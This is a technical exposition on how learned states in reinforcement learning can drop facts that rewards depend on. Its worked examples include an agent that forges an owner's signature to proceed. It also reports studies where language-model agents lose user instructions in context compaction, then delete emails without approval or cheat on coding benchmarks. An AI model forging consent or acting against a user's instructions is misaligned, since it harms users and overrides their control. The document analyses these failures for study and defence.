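Suppose a robot in an office sees its position and a light, which is red or green at random at each step. The colours at different steps are independent and affect nothing the robot sees later. Pressing a button earns 1 if the light is green at that moment and −1 if it is red.

One way to train a state is reconstruction, in which a second network rebuilds the latest observation from the state. Perfect reconstruction keeps the colour of the light, so the button reward is Markov. It doesn't require the state to keep anything from earlier observations, so a reward for a ball rolling towards the goal may not be Markov. Ni and colleagues point out that perfect reconstruction loses nothing if the latest observation is already a Markov state, as in a fully visible game. Real reconstruction is imperfect and tends to lose small details first. A ball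 two pixels wide covers 4 of the 7,056 pixels in an 84-by-84 image, so a network can make the total error very low without representing the ball. Allen and colleagues instead object that reconstruction penalises discarding anything, when the point of a compact state is to discard as much as possible.

Training a state to predict the next observation reverses both results. The state has to keep the ball's direction, because that affects the next image. It can drop the colour of the light, because red and green lead to the same probabilities for everything the robot will see. If it does, the button reward is no longer Markov. This is why Ni and colleagues list reward prediction as a separate condition when they define states that predict observations. If the robot observes its rewards, the state has to keep the colour too, because the next observation includes the reward and predicting the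 reward requires the colour.

Training on the reward keeps the colour but may keep too little for acting. When the robot is three steps from room B, for example, no single action earns anything yet. Designers therefore often add a second task, predicting the next state. A representation is a bisimulation if merged histories agree on the expected reward for every action and on the probabilities of the next state. It keeps whatever is needed to predict the training reward, now or later, and may drop everything else. Allen and colleagues note that such methods struggle when rewards are rare. If every reward so far has been 0, a constant state predicts both the rewards and itself perfectly. To make collapse to a constant state less likely, many methods hold the target state fixed during each update, so that the network can't make the prediction easier by changing the target.

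A separate reward predictor turns out to be unnecessary if the state already gives the optimal value of every action. Ni and colleagues prove that when such a state also predicts the next state, one can recover the expected reward from it:

$$r(z,a) = Q^*(z,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(z',a') \mid z,a\big]$$

Here $z$ is the learned state and $z'$ is the next one. This equation rearranges the usual one for optimal values. Both terms on the right depend only on $z$ and $a$, so the reward is Markov. The proof needs exact values after every history, but an agent in training gets good estimates only for the histories it visits. Values alone also aren't enough, because histories with equal values can differ in their next reward.

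### Inverse models and contrastive training

Allen and colleagues train a state representation on two tasks, neither of which involves predicting rewards or observations. In the first, an inverse model infers which action the agent took between two consecutive states. In the second, a contrastive task, the network classifies whether one state really followed another or came from elsewhere in the data. Their theorem says that the state is Markov, in their sense, if two quantities are the same whether computed from states or from raw observations. One is the probability of each action given two consecutive states. The other is the probability of the next state given the current one, divided by its probability in general.

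The inverse model alone does not guarantee a Markov state. In one four-state process, merging two states still allows the action to be inferred from every pair of consecutive states, but what happens next then depends on earlier steps. The network also learns nothing from the inverse model when the agent always takes the same action in the same state, because the action can then be predicted from the first state alone. The inverse model is most useful early in training, when the agent's actions vary.

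Like the usual equation for the Markov property, their definition involves only earlier states and actions, so it is weaker than the merged-histories test. The colour of the light doesn't help with either task, because it carries no information about the action and doesn't connect one observation to the next. A state that drops it satisfies both conditions. With that state, the average reward for pressing the button is 0 whatever the earlier states and actions were, even though the reward fails the merged-histories test. The theorem assumes that each observation identifies the underlying condition of the world, so it doesn't cover goals that need memory.

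Designers often want a state to drop such details. Allen and colleagues trained a state representation on noisy images of a 6-by-6 grid, using random movement and no rewards. They then froze the network and trained DQN on its output to reach a goal. The noise carried no information about that goal, and DQN learned as fast as a version that received the true coordinates. On a set of simulated control tasks with camera input, adding their objective to a strong existing method made learning faster on four tasks and slower on one.

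### Choosing a state by code length

Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, compares candidate representations by how briefly they let one write down the agent's experience. The cost of $\phi$ is a number of bits:

$$\mathrm{Cost}(\phi) = \mathrm{CL}(\text{states} \mid \text{actions}) + \mathrm{CL}(\text{rewards} \mid \text{states, actions}) + \mathrm{CL}(\phi)$$

CL stands for code length. A very coarse state makes the first term small, but the rewards then look random and take many bits to record. Rewards are easy to predict from a very fine state, but the states then take many bits to record. A search algorithm can split and merge states at random and mostly keep changes that reduce the total code length.

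Hutter works this out for the coin-flip example, in which the reward is twice the previous flip plus the current one. With the last term set to 0, the formulas give these costs for 1,000 flips:

| Flips in the state | Bits for states | Bits for rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2,015 | 2,015 |
| Last one | 1,009 | 1,027 | 2,036 |
| Last two | 1,048 | 48 | 1,096 |
| Last three | 1,195 | 84 | 1,279 |

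The state with two flips takes the fewest bits, and it holds exactly the information needed to predict the reward. Hutter claims that, in general, the best $\phi$ keeps all and only the information relevant to predicting rewards, which holds when there is enough data. With 20 flips, the empty state takes slightly fewer bits by these formulas, 46 against 48, but the formulas ignore constant terms, so the crossover point is approximate.

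Code length depends on how often each reward occurs, not on its size. Suppose an agent proceeds with a signed form 1,000 times, having forged the signature once. If the state doesn't distinguish forged from genuine signatures, recording the one exception takes about 11 bits, whether the penalty is −10 or −10,000. A larger state that makes the distinction would save those bits, but each extra probability it requires takes about 5 bits, so a few of them would cancel the saving. Someone concerned about rare disasters would want to weight errors by their size.

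The table below lists what perfect training guarantees for each objective. A particular network may keep more, and imperfect training may keep less.

| Training objective | Differences the state must keep | Rewards certain to be Markov |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the latest observation | Everything in that observation | Those that depend only on the latest observation and the action |
| Predict the next observation, with an updatable state | Whatever affects later observations | Those that depend only on the action and the next observation |
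| Predict the next state only | None | Those that depend only on the action |
| Estimate optimal values only | Differences in optimal value | None in general, even the training reward |
| Estimate optimal values and predict the next state | Whatever the training reward needs | The training reward |
| Predict the reward and the next state (bisimulation) | Whatever the training reward needs | The training reward |
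| Inverse model and contrastive task | Whatever reveals the action or connects consecutive observations | None in general, though the averaged reward does not depend on earlier states |
| Minimise code length | Whatever predicts the training reward often enough to repay its cost | The training reward, approximately and with enough data |

### The register and the rightful owner

The light stops mattering after one step, but some facts, such as rightful ownership, matter to people for decades even though nothing later depends on them. On a view that goes back to the philosopher John Locke, who rightfully owns a house depends on whether every transfer in the chain was legitimate. The world stores only a register with a name in it, not the chain of transfers.

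Suppose an agent that manages rents sees Ana sell her house to Ben in one history, and sees Ben forge Ana's signature in another. In both, the registrar then enters Ben's name, and nothing the agent observes afterwards depends on which happened. Ownership is then causally inert, but it isn't hidden, because the agent saw the sale or the forgery. A reward for sending the rent to the rightful owner is therefore Markov relative to the full history.

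Let $\phi_{\text{obs}}$ merge two histories whenever they give the same probabilities for all later observations, whatever the agent does. The argument that produced $\phi^*$ for rewards also shows that $\phi_{\text{obs}}$ is the coarsest updatable state that predicts observations perfectly. It merges the sale with the forgery, so the rent reward is not Markov relative to it. Better prediction can't make the reward Markov, because the predictions are already perfect.

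A fact that is out of sight isn't necessarily inert. If there is an apple in a closed kitchen, anyone who opens the door will see it, so a good predictor has to remember it. Personal identity is closer to the ownership case. If someone replaced a person with a perfect copy, every later observation could be the same, and many people would still care which of the two was there.

Facts like these usually leave traces. Ana remembers that she never sold the house, her bank has no record of a payment, and she may complain. People settle disputes about property or identity using only such traces, so a state that keeps the traces may keep everything anyone could use. This seems right about strictly inert facts, which leave no traces, but such facts are probably rare. For other facts, training to predict observations rewards keeping a trace only as much as it improves the predictions. Suppose half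 of these transfers are forgeries, and a forgery leads to a complaint the agent will see 2% of the time, while a sale never does. Remembering which one happened reduces a predictor's loss by about 0.01 bits on average. A single fair coin flip adds 1 bit to the loss, and a camera image can add many thousands.

The network may also learn the trace instead of the fact. If the register lists the rightful owner in almost all the training data, "the person the register lists" fits that data nearly as well as "the person with a legitimate chain of transfers", and it is simpler to compute. The two descriptions can pick out different people if someone, including the agent, alters the register.

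### When the reward changes after training

A state learned from one reward keeps the facts that determine that reward, but may drop facts that a later reward depends on. Suppose an engineer trains the agent that can ask an owner for a signature or forge one, and at first gives a reward of 1 for proceeding with any signed form. The granted and forged histories then have the same expected reward for every action, and the run ends afterwards in both, so a bisimulation may merge them. If the engineer later notices the mistake and changes the reward for proceeding after a forgery to −10, the new reward is not Markov relative to the merged state.

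Retraining only the part of the network that predicts reward from the state would not help, because that part receives the same input in both cases and so must give the same output. The engineer has to retrain the state as well, on data that still includes who signed. This follows from the definitions, but a real network might happen to have kept the difference.

Different rewards can depend on very different details. In Hutter's example, small details of a camera image are irrelevant when driving a car, but when buying a painting they can show whether it is an original or a copy, which greatly affects the price. Only a representation that merges nothing would be safe for every possible purpose.

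A more practical option is to train the state to predict a fixed list of facts that many rewards might depend on. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* calls these facts outcomes and constructs states from predictions of them. The outcomes aren't specific to any one task, and skills learned on such states sped up learning in tasks the agent had never seen. A corrected reward is then safe if it depends only on outcomes in the list, so someone still has to think of outcomes such as "who signed" before training starts.

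### A key the network can ignore

A learned state can drop even a fact that the current reward depends on, if the agent's own behavior makes something else a good substitute. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) studies this in a corridor with locations numbered 0 to 6, a key at one end and a door at the other. Reaching the door gives a reward of 1 with the key and 0 without it, and each step subtracts 0.01. The agent observes its location and whether it has the key. In training it always starts at location 2, near the key.

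The reward is not Markov relative to location alone. But an agent that fetches the key first always has it by the time it reaches location 6, next to the door, so location is enough to predict the reward along its usual route. Location is a good guide to whether the agent has the key even early in training. An agent that moves at random has the key on 83% of its visits to location 6, and one that takes the best action 90% of the time has it on 99.9%.

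Suau compared two training signals. The first weights each action by its expected return. At location 6, moving right is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it. A weight of 0 produces no update, so nothing directly discourages the agent from moving right without the key. The second signal, the advantage, subtracts the average value at that location:

| Agent | Moving right with the key | Moving right without the key |
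|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| Best action 90% of the time | 0.006 | −0.994 |

The rare visit without the key now produces the largest update. The two signals have the same average effect on the policy over unlimited data. They differ in practice because training uses small samples, which may include no visits without the key.

Suau trained agents on each signal in this corridor and in two other small grid environments, with 10 runs per setting. He then tested them off their usual routes, for example by starting them at location 6 without the key. Agents trained on advantages did well in both the original and the altered environments, while those trained on raw values did poorly in the altered ones. In one of the other environments, a coloured signal at the start shows which way to go. After 100,000 steps, the agent trained on raw values largely ignored the signal except at the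 start. Rescaling the advantages within each batch, a common default, removed the benefit. Larger batches helped the raw-value agents in two of the three environments. The three environments were designed to expose the problem, and Suau draws no conclusions about more complex settings.

### What recurrent memory retains

The structure of the reward matters even more when the agent has to remember the relevant fact than when it can see it, as it could see the key in the corridor. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) compared five recurrent networks, which update an internal state at each step, with one network that has no memory. In their hardest task, the agent has to cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sends it back, but the path stays the same, so the agent can learn it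 by trial and error within a run.

The ordinary reward is 1 for reaching a visible goal. A reward machine with a single state can reproduce this reward, because it depends only on whether the agent has just reached the goal. The path affects the transitions but not the reward, so the network can predict the reward without remembering the path. Malegaonkar and colleagues also tried a reward of 0.1 for each step of progress along the path, and another that came about as often but only for re-entering known squares. The last column below shows the ordinary reward with a bonus for visiting new places. All figures are the share of test runs in which the agent succeeded, averaged over 10 training runs.

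| Network | Goal only | Progress on the path | Known squares | Goal and novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Frequent reward helped only when the agent needed the path to earn it. The novelty bonus gave no information about the path either, but it made the agent explore more, and the networks with the most suitable memory could then use what the agent found. In a second task, the agent has to find an object near its starting point and later turn towards a matching one. Three of the memory networks did no better than chance with the ordinary reward but succeeded in 91% to 98% of test runs with the bonus.

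Malegaonkar and colleagues measured the agent's success but not what its memory contained. A low score could mean that the network did not retain the path, or that the agent never explored enough of it to have anything to retain. The results therefore fit the idea that networks keep what their reward requires, but they don't rule out poor exploration as the cause of low scores.

### Summaries in language-model agents

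A language-model agent often receives all the text of its session so far, called its context. Any reward that depends on this text is Markov relative to the full context. But a model can accept only a limited amount of text at once, and long tasks exceed the limit. The software around the model then shortens the context by truncation, which deletes the oldest text, or by compaction, which replaces earlier text with a model-written summary.

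Suppose a user begins one session with "don't delete any emails until I confirm" and another without it, and both sessions produce the same summary. Deleting an email without confirmation violates the user's instruction in the first session but is fine in the second. A reward that reflects the user's wishes therefore fails the merged-histories test, although it was Markov before the summary replaced the full history.

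This happens often. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted instructions of this kind into long chats, tool-using sessions and research sessions, then had several models summarise them. On average, the compaction methods they tested retained 17% of the instructions. Keeping only the five most recent turns lost nearly all the instructions from the start. Most of the summarisers were open-weight models, but retention for the one proprietary model, GPT-5.4-mini, ranged from 98% down to 6.7% depending on session type. Context length also mattered a great deal. In the tool-using sessions, retention was around 90% for contexts of 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and fell as the context grew to 100,000.

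In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told. None of 100 sessions had an unapproved deletion before compaction, and 30 did afterwards. Only 25 of the summaries kept the instruction. Unapproved deletions occurred in 2 of those 25 sessions, compared with 28 of the 75 whose summaries dropped it.

Stronger models also lose instructions, and they lose some kinds more than others. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild a program under three rules: they could not copy the original, use the internet, or derive their version from the original. The instructions for writing summaries explicitly called for constraints that should persist, but the first summary still omitted 0.92 of the three rules on average, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.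 Averaged over all summaries, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

One would expect this steady loss, since a running summary is an updatable state. Once two histories have the same summary, they stay merged until new text distinguishes them. The agent can recover a fact from a file on disk by reading the file again, but it can't recover a rule that the user stated only once in conversation once the summary drops it.

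Salle and colleagues found the corresponding pattern in 269 user instructions from 44 real coding sessions. The next summary dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Language models extracted the instructions and judged whether they were dropped. The overall loss was 19% with the first judge and 24.5% with a second, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between the categories is large enough that this probably doesn't matter much.

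Benchmark scores hardly reflect any of this. For the two models with the largest context limits, scores stayed about the same whether compaction happened early and often or late and rarely. The summary and the files together contain what the agent needs to pass the tests, so the benchmark's reward can stay close to Markov while the user's does not. The lost rules don't explain why agents start to cheat, because in these runs cheating began before the first summary. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may be less likely to write it down.

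Wang and colleagues tested a simple repair in which a small model reads each user message, copies any standing instruction to a separate list, and appends the list to every summary. This raised retention to 90–95%. In test questions about what to do next, the share of answers that followed the instruction rose from about 54% to 93–96%. But an agent may still disobey an instruction that is kept in the state. In the email experiment, when the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, 13 of 100 sessions still had unapproved deletions.

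## How an agent behaves when its state omits what the reward depends on

An agent whose state has dropped a relevant fact still receives rewards that depend on that fact. Suppose $\phi$ merges several histories into a state $s$, and the agent estimates the reward for action $a$ in $s$ by averaging what it has received there. With enough data, the estimate approaches

$$\bar r(s,a) = \sum_{h:\,\phi(h)=s} B(h \mid s,a)\, R(h,a)$$

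The weight $B(h \mid s,a)$ is the fraction of the times the agent took $a$ in $s$ for which the history was $h$. If the reward is Markov relative to $\phi$, every $R(h,a)$ in the sum is the same, so the weights don't matter. Otherwise the estimate depends on the weights, and so on how the data was produced.

Chandak, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments*, prove that Q-learning converges to averages of this kind when an agent follows a fixed, partly random policy and treats its state as Markov, whether or not it is. The estimates solve the usual equations, with long-run averages in place of the true rewards and transition probabilities. An engineer therefore cannot tell from convergence whether the state omits something.

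### How the estimate depends on the policy

In the permission example with the form-only state, let $w$ be the share of genuine signatures among the signed forms with which the agent proceeds. The estimated reward for proceeding is

$$w \times 1 + (1-w) \times (-10) = 11w - 10$$

This is positive only if $w$ exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. The share depends on how often the agent asks. If it asks in a fraction $p$ of runs and signs the form itself in the rest, and then treats all signed forms alike,

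$$w = \frac{0.8\,p}{0.8\,p + (1-p)}$$

| Runs in which the agent asks | Genuine share $w$ | Estimated reward for proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.44 | −5.11 |
| 90% | 0.88 | −0.34 |
| 95% | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

The office and the owner's wishes are the same in every row. The estimate changes sign when the agent asks in about 93% of runs, so a small change in the first decision can reverse what the agent learns about the second.

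With some omissions, the average reward for an action does not depend on the agent's policy. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* shows that if the agent chooses its actions using only its states, the relative weights of histories that share the same sequence of states and actions depend only on the environment. In the variant where the owner answers aloud and the state is just the step number, the sequence is the same whether the owner says yes or no, so proceeding averages −1.2 however often the agent does it. In the form-only case, the merged histories differ in the agent's own first action, so the policy sets their weights.

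Data from someone who knows more than the agent can distort even the first kind of average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) works through a case about replacing engines. At each period an engine has one of two grades, with equal probability. A low-mileage engine that stays in service deteriorates with probability 0.3 under one grade and 0.7 under the other. The operator who produced the records kept the first kind 25% of the time and the second kind 75% of the time. Three quarters of the recorded decisions to keep an engine therefore involve the worse grade, and the records without the grade give a deterioration rate of

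$$0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 0.7 = 0.6$$

Under a new policy that always keeps low-mileage engines, both grades would occur equally often and the rate would be 0.5. The biased rate lowers the estimated value of that policy from 5.34 to 4.74. In the survey's simulation, averaging over the grades in their true proportions removes nearly all the error, but this requires a record of the grade.

The error in that case is in the transitions, but the same error can occur in the rewards. Suppose a careful employee handles the forms, knows who signed each one, and proceeds only when the signature is genuine. Every recorded case of proceeding has a reward of 1, even if half the signed forms in the office are forgeries. An agent that learned from these records, and whose state includes only the form, would predict a reward of 1 for proceeding with any signed form, including a forged one.

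### Planning from data in which the agent always asked

Now suppose the agent gathered its own data. It always asked, and once it saw the form, it sometimes proceeded and sometimes stopped. Every signed form in the data is genuine, so $w = 1$ and the estimated reward for proceeding is 1. The agent also knows, perhaps from a simulator, that it would always get a signed form if it did the signing itself. The transitions are Markov.

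The agent now plans by working out the expected return of each first action. It will proceed if the form is signed and stop if it is blank, so it calculates

$$\text{ask: } -0.1 + 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.7 \qquad\quad \text{sign: } 0 + 1 = 1.0$$

The agent signs the form, proceeds, and receives −10. The table covers each policy that uses the form-only state and stops at a blank form. It compares the reward the agent expects from the policy with the reward the policy earns.

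| First action | With a signed form | Return the agent expects | Actual expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Proceed | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Ask | Stop | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Sign | Proceed | 1.0 | −10 |
| Sign | Stop | 0 | 0 |

Three of the four expectations are correct. The agent picks the incorrect one because it is the highest, and a planner that chooses the highest estimate tends to select any large overestimate.

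With the full history, asking is worth 0.7 and signing is worth 0, so no policy that uses the full history does better than the first policy in the table. The form-only state is therefore enough for optimal behaviour. The agent fails because it uses one reward estimate for two situations, only one of which appeared in the data.

More representative data would not lead this planner to ask. Let $V$ be the value it assigns to having a signed form. The planner can always stop for 0, so $V$ is never negative. Asking is worth $-0.1 + 0.8V$ and signing is worth $V$, so the planner values signing at least 0.1 more than asking, whatever the data contain. The share $w$ affects only what the agent does after signing. It proceeds if $w$ is above 10/11 and stops if $w$ is below. Either way, it does not get the 0.7 available to an agent with the same state.

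It may also take a long time to discover that forging is bad. Suppose the estimate rests on 1,000 genuine cases and the agent replans after every run. After $k$ forgeries the estimate is

$$\frac{1000 - 10k}{1000 + k}$$

which reaches 0 after 100 forgeries. By then the agent has received −1,000 in total, where asking would have earned about 70. An agent that moved its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward would fall from 1 to −0.1 after a single forgery, but it would then sign and stop, not ask.

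Agents that compare the average returns of whole runs can avoid this trap because they don't need a separate value for having a signed form. As long as such an agent proceeds with signed forms, its runs average 0.7 when they begin with asking and −10 when they begin with signing, so it learns to ask. But its success depends on how it behaves at first. If it begins by choosing at random, signed forms will often lead to −10, and it may learn to stop at them before it learns to ask. Asking then only lowers its return by 0.1, so it learns to sign and stop for a return of 0. Changing either choice alone would lower its return, and it would have to change both to reach 0.7.

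An engineer can repair the reward instead of the state, but only by knowing in advance which action to penalize. If signing carries a penalty of more than 0.3, it has an expected return below 0.7, so the planner asks instead. With a penalty of 11 for signing and a reward of 1 for proceeding with any signed form, forging and proceeding gets the correct total of −10. Forging and stopping now gets −11 instead of 0, which an owner might not mind. This reward is Markov relative to the form-only state because it penalizes the forgery while the state and action still identify it.

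### When the state prevents good behaviour

The situation is different if the agent has no control over who signs. Suppose someone else completes the form while the agent watches. The owner signs with probability 0.8, and otherwise a colleague forges the signature. The agent then proceeds or stops, with the same rewards as before.

An agent that uses its full history proceeds only after seeing the owner sign, and earns

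$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.8$$

With the form-only state, proceeding averages $11 \times 0.8 - 10 = -1.2$ and stopping gives 0. Choosing at random between them gives an average between the two, so the agent can earn at most 0 on average. Its estimate of −1.2 is accurate for every policy that acts on the form, and it chooses the best action its state allows. It still averages 0.8 less than it could if its state included what the reward depends on, and better estimation can't recover that difference.

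A dropped user instruction is usually an omission of this second kind. The agent does not control whether the user said to keep all emails until they confirm. Once the summary has lost that instruction, the agent has to treat sessions where the user gave it the same as sessions where they didn't. It could ask the user again, if its state can hold the answer.

Xu, Maasch and Gan (2026), in *From Causal Graphs to Markovian States*, give a general version as a lemma. An omitted fact is true with probability $p$, and the agent has two actions, one of which succeeds only if the fact is true and the other only if it is false. Success is worth 1. An agent that knows the fact always succeeds. One that doesn't has to commit to the same action in both cases, and its best result is

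$$\max\{p,\, 1-p\}$$

Omitting the fact from the state halves the agent's return if the fact is as likely to be true as false, but lowers it by only 0.01 if the fact is true 99% of the time.

Xu and colleagues use the lemma to justify a procedure for choosing a state. The procedure uses a causal graph, which shows which variables directly affect which others over time. Working backwards from the last step, it keeps the variables that directly affect the reward at each step and those needed to predict what later states must contain. They prove that if any variable is removed from the resulting state, then in at least one environment with the same graph, the state is no longer Markov or the agent can no longer do as well. The designer's own environment may not be one of these. In the original permission example, the state omits a fact that directly affects the reward, yet the best possible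 return stays at 0.7. A designer therefore can't tell from the graph alone whether omitting a variable will lower the best possible return.

### Bounds on the loss

A designer who can limit the differences between merged histories can also limit the damage. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, state a bound for runs of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1. It uses two quantities:

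- $\eta_R$ is the largest difference in expected reward between two merged situations for the same action.
- $\eta_P$ is the largest difference between their next-state probabilities, where one adds up the absolute differences over all next states. It can be at most 2.

They combine these into a single scale:

$$\epsilon_{\text{rep}} = H\,\eta_R + \tfrac{1}{2} H^2\, \eta_P$$

The first term arises because the agent can misjudge the reward by up to $\eta_R$ at each of the $H$ steps. An error in the next-state probabilities also affects every later step. With $n$ steps remaining, the agent can misjudge the total future reward by up to $n\,\eta_P$, and adding this up over the run gives roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}H^2\eta_P$.

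The best return in the averaged model is within $\epsilon_{\text{rep}}$ of the true best return, and the model's predicted return for any policy on the state is within $\epsilon_{\text{rep}}$ of that policy's actual return. An agent that plans perfectly in the averaged model therefore falls short of the true best return by at most $2\epsilon_{\text{rep}}$. In a 20-step run where the highest possible return is 20, a reward difference of 0.01 adds 0.2 to $\epsilon_{\text{rep}}$, while a transition difference of 0.01 adds 2.

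For the form-only state, we can rescale the rewards so that −10 becomes 0 and 1 stays 1. Then $\eta_R = 1$, $\eta_P = 0$ and $H = 2$, so the scale is 2. This is the largest return possible in two steps, so the bound excludes no possible loss. The planner that forges loses 10.7 in the original units, or 0.97 after rescaling, but the agent that asks and proceeds uses the same state and loses nothing. The bound depends only on the worst pair of merged situations, regardless of whether a good policy would ever reach both.

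If the merger causes a loss, more experience may not reduce it. Kandemir and Çelikok study agents that explore by favouring actions that could still turn out to be very good. These agents' total loss has one part that grows more and more slowly as they learn and another proportional to $\epsilon_{\text{rep}}$ times the number of runs. In the worst case, any agent that bases its actions on the same state representation has a total loss that grows in proportion to the number of runs.

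Chandak and colleagues give a bound in terms of prediction. Suppose that replacing the history with the state never changes the probability of any event concerning the next observation by more than $\varepsilon$. The values that Q-learning finds then differ from the true values by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the error is at most 1, while the highest possible value is 10. But this result assumes that the reward depends only on the agent's state, its action and the next observation. The rent reward in the ownership example doesn't meet that condition when the state includes only the name in the register, so the agent can be badly wrong about who should get the rent even with $\varepsilon = 0$.

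### Good behaviour with a state that is not Markov

Merging histories is harmless, whatever the weights, when the merged histories have the same optimal value for each action. Hutter's result about such mergers follows from the equation for optimal values given earlier, which sets each $Q^*(h,a)$ equal to the expected next reward plus the discounted optimal value of the next history. If we average both sides over the histories that $\phi$ merges, the left side doesn't change, because it is an average of equal numbers. The right side becomes the corresponding expression for an MDP built from the averaged rewards and transitions. The true values therefore solve the averaged MDP's equations, and since those equations have only one solution, a planner that uses the averaged MDP finds the true values.

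The earlier example with $\gamma = 0.5$, where an action gives either 1 immediately or 2 a step later, shows how the errors cancel. If the history with the immediate reward has weight $w$, the average immediate reward is $w$ and the average discounted later reward is $0.5 \times 2(1-w) = 1-w$. These add up to 1 for every $w$, so the value estimate stays the same even when a change in policy changes the reward estimate.

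Hutter also shows that a state of this kind need not be large. One can round the optimal value of each action and merge all histories with the same rounded values. If values lie between 0 and 10, rounding to the nearest 0.1 leaves 101 possibilities per action, and so at most 10,201 states for two actions, however complicated the environment is. Rounding makes the agent perform slightly worse. A practical obstacle is that constructing the state requires knowing the optimal values, and Hutter says it is not obvious that the result will help design better algorithms.

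In principle, a state could hold even less information, recording only which action is best. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* notes that this is enough for optimal behaviour but not for learning it, even in simple MDPs. The form-only state doesn't determine the best action, which is to proceed after a genuine signature and to stop after a forgery. It permits optimal behaviour only because the optimal policy never leads to the forged history.

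*Commit to the Bit* (Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach, 2026) shows that a small change to Q-learning lets it succeed in many cases where merged situations have different values. The simplest example is a corridor. At the start, the agent can go left and end the run for a reward of −1, or go right to the far end for a total of 0. Its state merges the positions inside the corridor. Going right is best at all of them, but their optimal values differ, so Hutter's condition fails. In simulations repeated 1,000 times, ordinary Q-learning made no progress even in very short corridors.

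Committed Q-learning makes the agent keep the action it chose on entering a state until its state changes. The agent then learns the value of entering the corridor and continuing in one direction, which it needs to decide whether to enter. Keeping the same action does not make the final policy worse, because that policy assigns one choice to each state anyway. The choice can be a fixed probability distribution over actions, which helps because a policy without memory sometimes does better by acting at random.

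Eberhard and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to the best policy that uses only the current state. They assume standard conditions on exploration and step sizes, that runs eventually end, and a condition they call rewire-robustness. Rewiring an environment changes which of the existing entrances the agent uses to enter a merged state, but changes nothing inside that state. The environment is rewire-robust if every policy that is optimal after such a change is also optimal in the original. This condition is strictly weaker than requiring merged situations to have the same optimal action values. The corridor satisfies it because going right is best wherever the agent enters.

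Their reward depends only on which state the agent enters, so the permission example doesn't fit their framework as it stands. It fits if we make approved work and forbidden work separate final states and attach the penalty for asking to a waiting step. The agent can then reach the merged state, a signed form, with the owner's consent or without it. We can rewire the example so that asking leads to forged forms and signing leads to genuine ones. The best policy in the rewired version is to sign and proceed, which earns −10 in the original, so the example is not rewire-robust and the theorem doesn't apply.

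No version of Q-learning that stores one value for the signed form could succeed here, for the same reason the planner failed. Asking would look better than signing only if that value were below −0.5, but the option to stop keeps it at 0 or above. Eberhard and colleagues give a similar example, in which the agent gets one decision right only if the merged state's value is below 0 and another only if it is above 0.

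### Testing for an omitted fact

One test for an omission is to train two reward predictors on the same data. The first receives the agent's state and action, and the second also receives something from the history, such as who signed the form. If the second predicts better on new data by more than chance would explain, the reward is not Markov relative to the state.

With unlimited data, adding the full history reduces the mean squared error by the average of

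$$\big(R(h,a) - \bar r(\phi(h),a)\big)^2$$

In the cases where the agent proceeds with a signed form, this comes to $121\,w(1-w)$. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between asking and signing, the reduction is about 30, which is easy to notice. If it asks in 99% of runs, the reduction is 1.5. If only one signed form in a thousand is a forgery, it is 0.12. A rare difference therefore has little effect on the average error, even though the rewards are still 1 and −10. It's safer to look at the largest differences between merged histories as well as the average improvement.

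If the agent always asks, $w = 1$ and the reduction is 0. Every signed form in the data comes from the owner, so knowing who signed adds nothing, and the form-only state predicts every reward perfectly. More runs of the same kind would not change this. The same data leads the planner to forge, so the test misses the error just when it is about to matter most. Adding some forgeries would not help if the agent always stopped after them, because the reward for stopping is 0 whoever signed. To reveal the problem, the data must contain both merged histories followed by the same action, with different rewards for that action.

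Statisticians have developed formal tests of the Markov property, but these face the same limitation. Xu and colleagues note that standard tests of whether two variables are independent assume unrelated samples, whereas successive steps of a run are related. Newer tests allow for dependence over time, but how to adapt them to data in which the agent's policy determines which cases appear is still an open question. As with the definition, a tester should compare the state with the raw history, not only with a list of earlier states. No test of this kind can detect a fact that was never in the history.

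One could instead check whether the agent performs better with more history, but this is weaker evidence. Xu and colleagues let a game-playing agent with a recurrent memory use its earlier memory states as well as the current one. Its average score rose by 35% in the Atari game Krull and by 26% in BattleZone, though the BattleZone result varied widely. They suggest that the memory had been losing useful information. But in simulated tasks where they knew the causal graph, networks given only the minimal sufficient state did worse than networks given a window of recent observations in three of four settings. Redundant inputs can make learning easier for a network, so better performance with more history doesn't show that the original state omitted anything.

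An agent that chooses its own representation can make the problem worse. Kandemir and Çelikok consider an agent that scores candidate representations by how well each predicts its own next state. A coarse candidate has less to predict, so it can score higher than the correct one even if it merges situations that call for different actions. Once the agent acts using the coarse representation, the states it records provide no evidence against that choice. In their example, the agent loses a similar amount in every run indefinitely.

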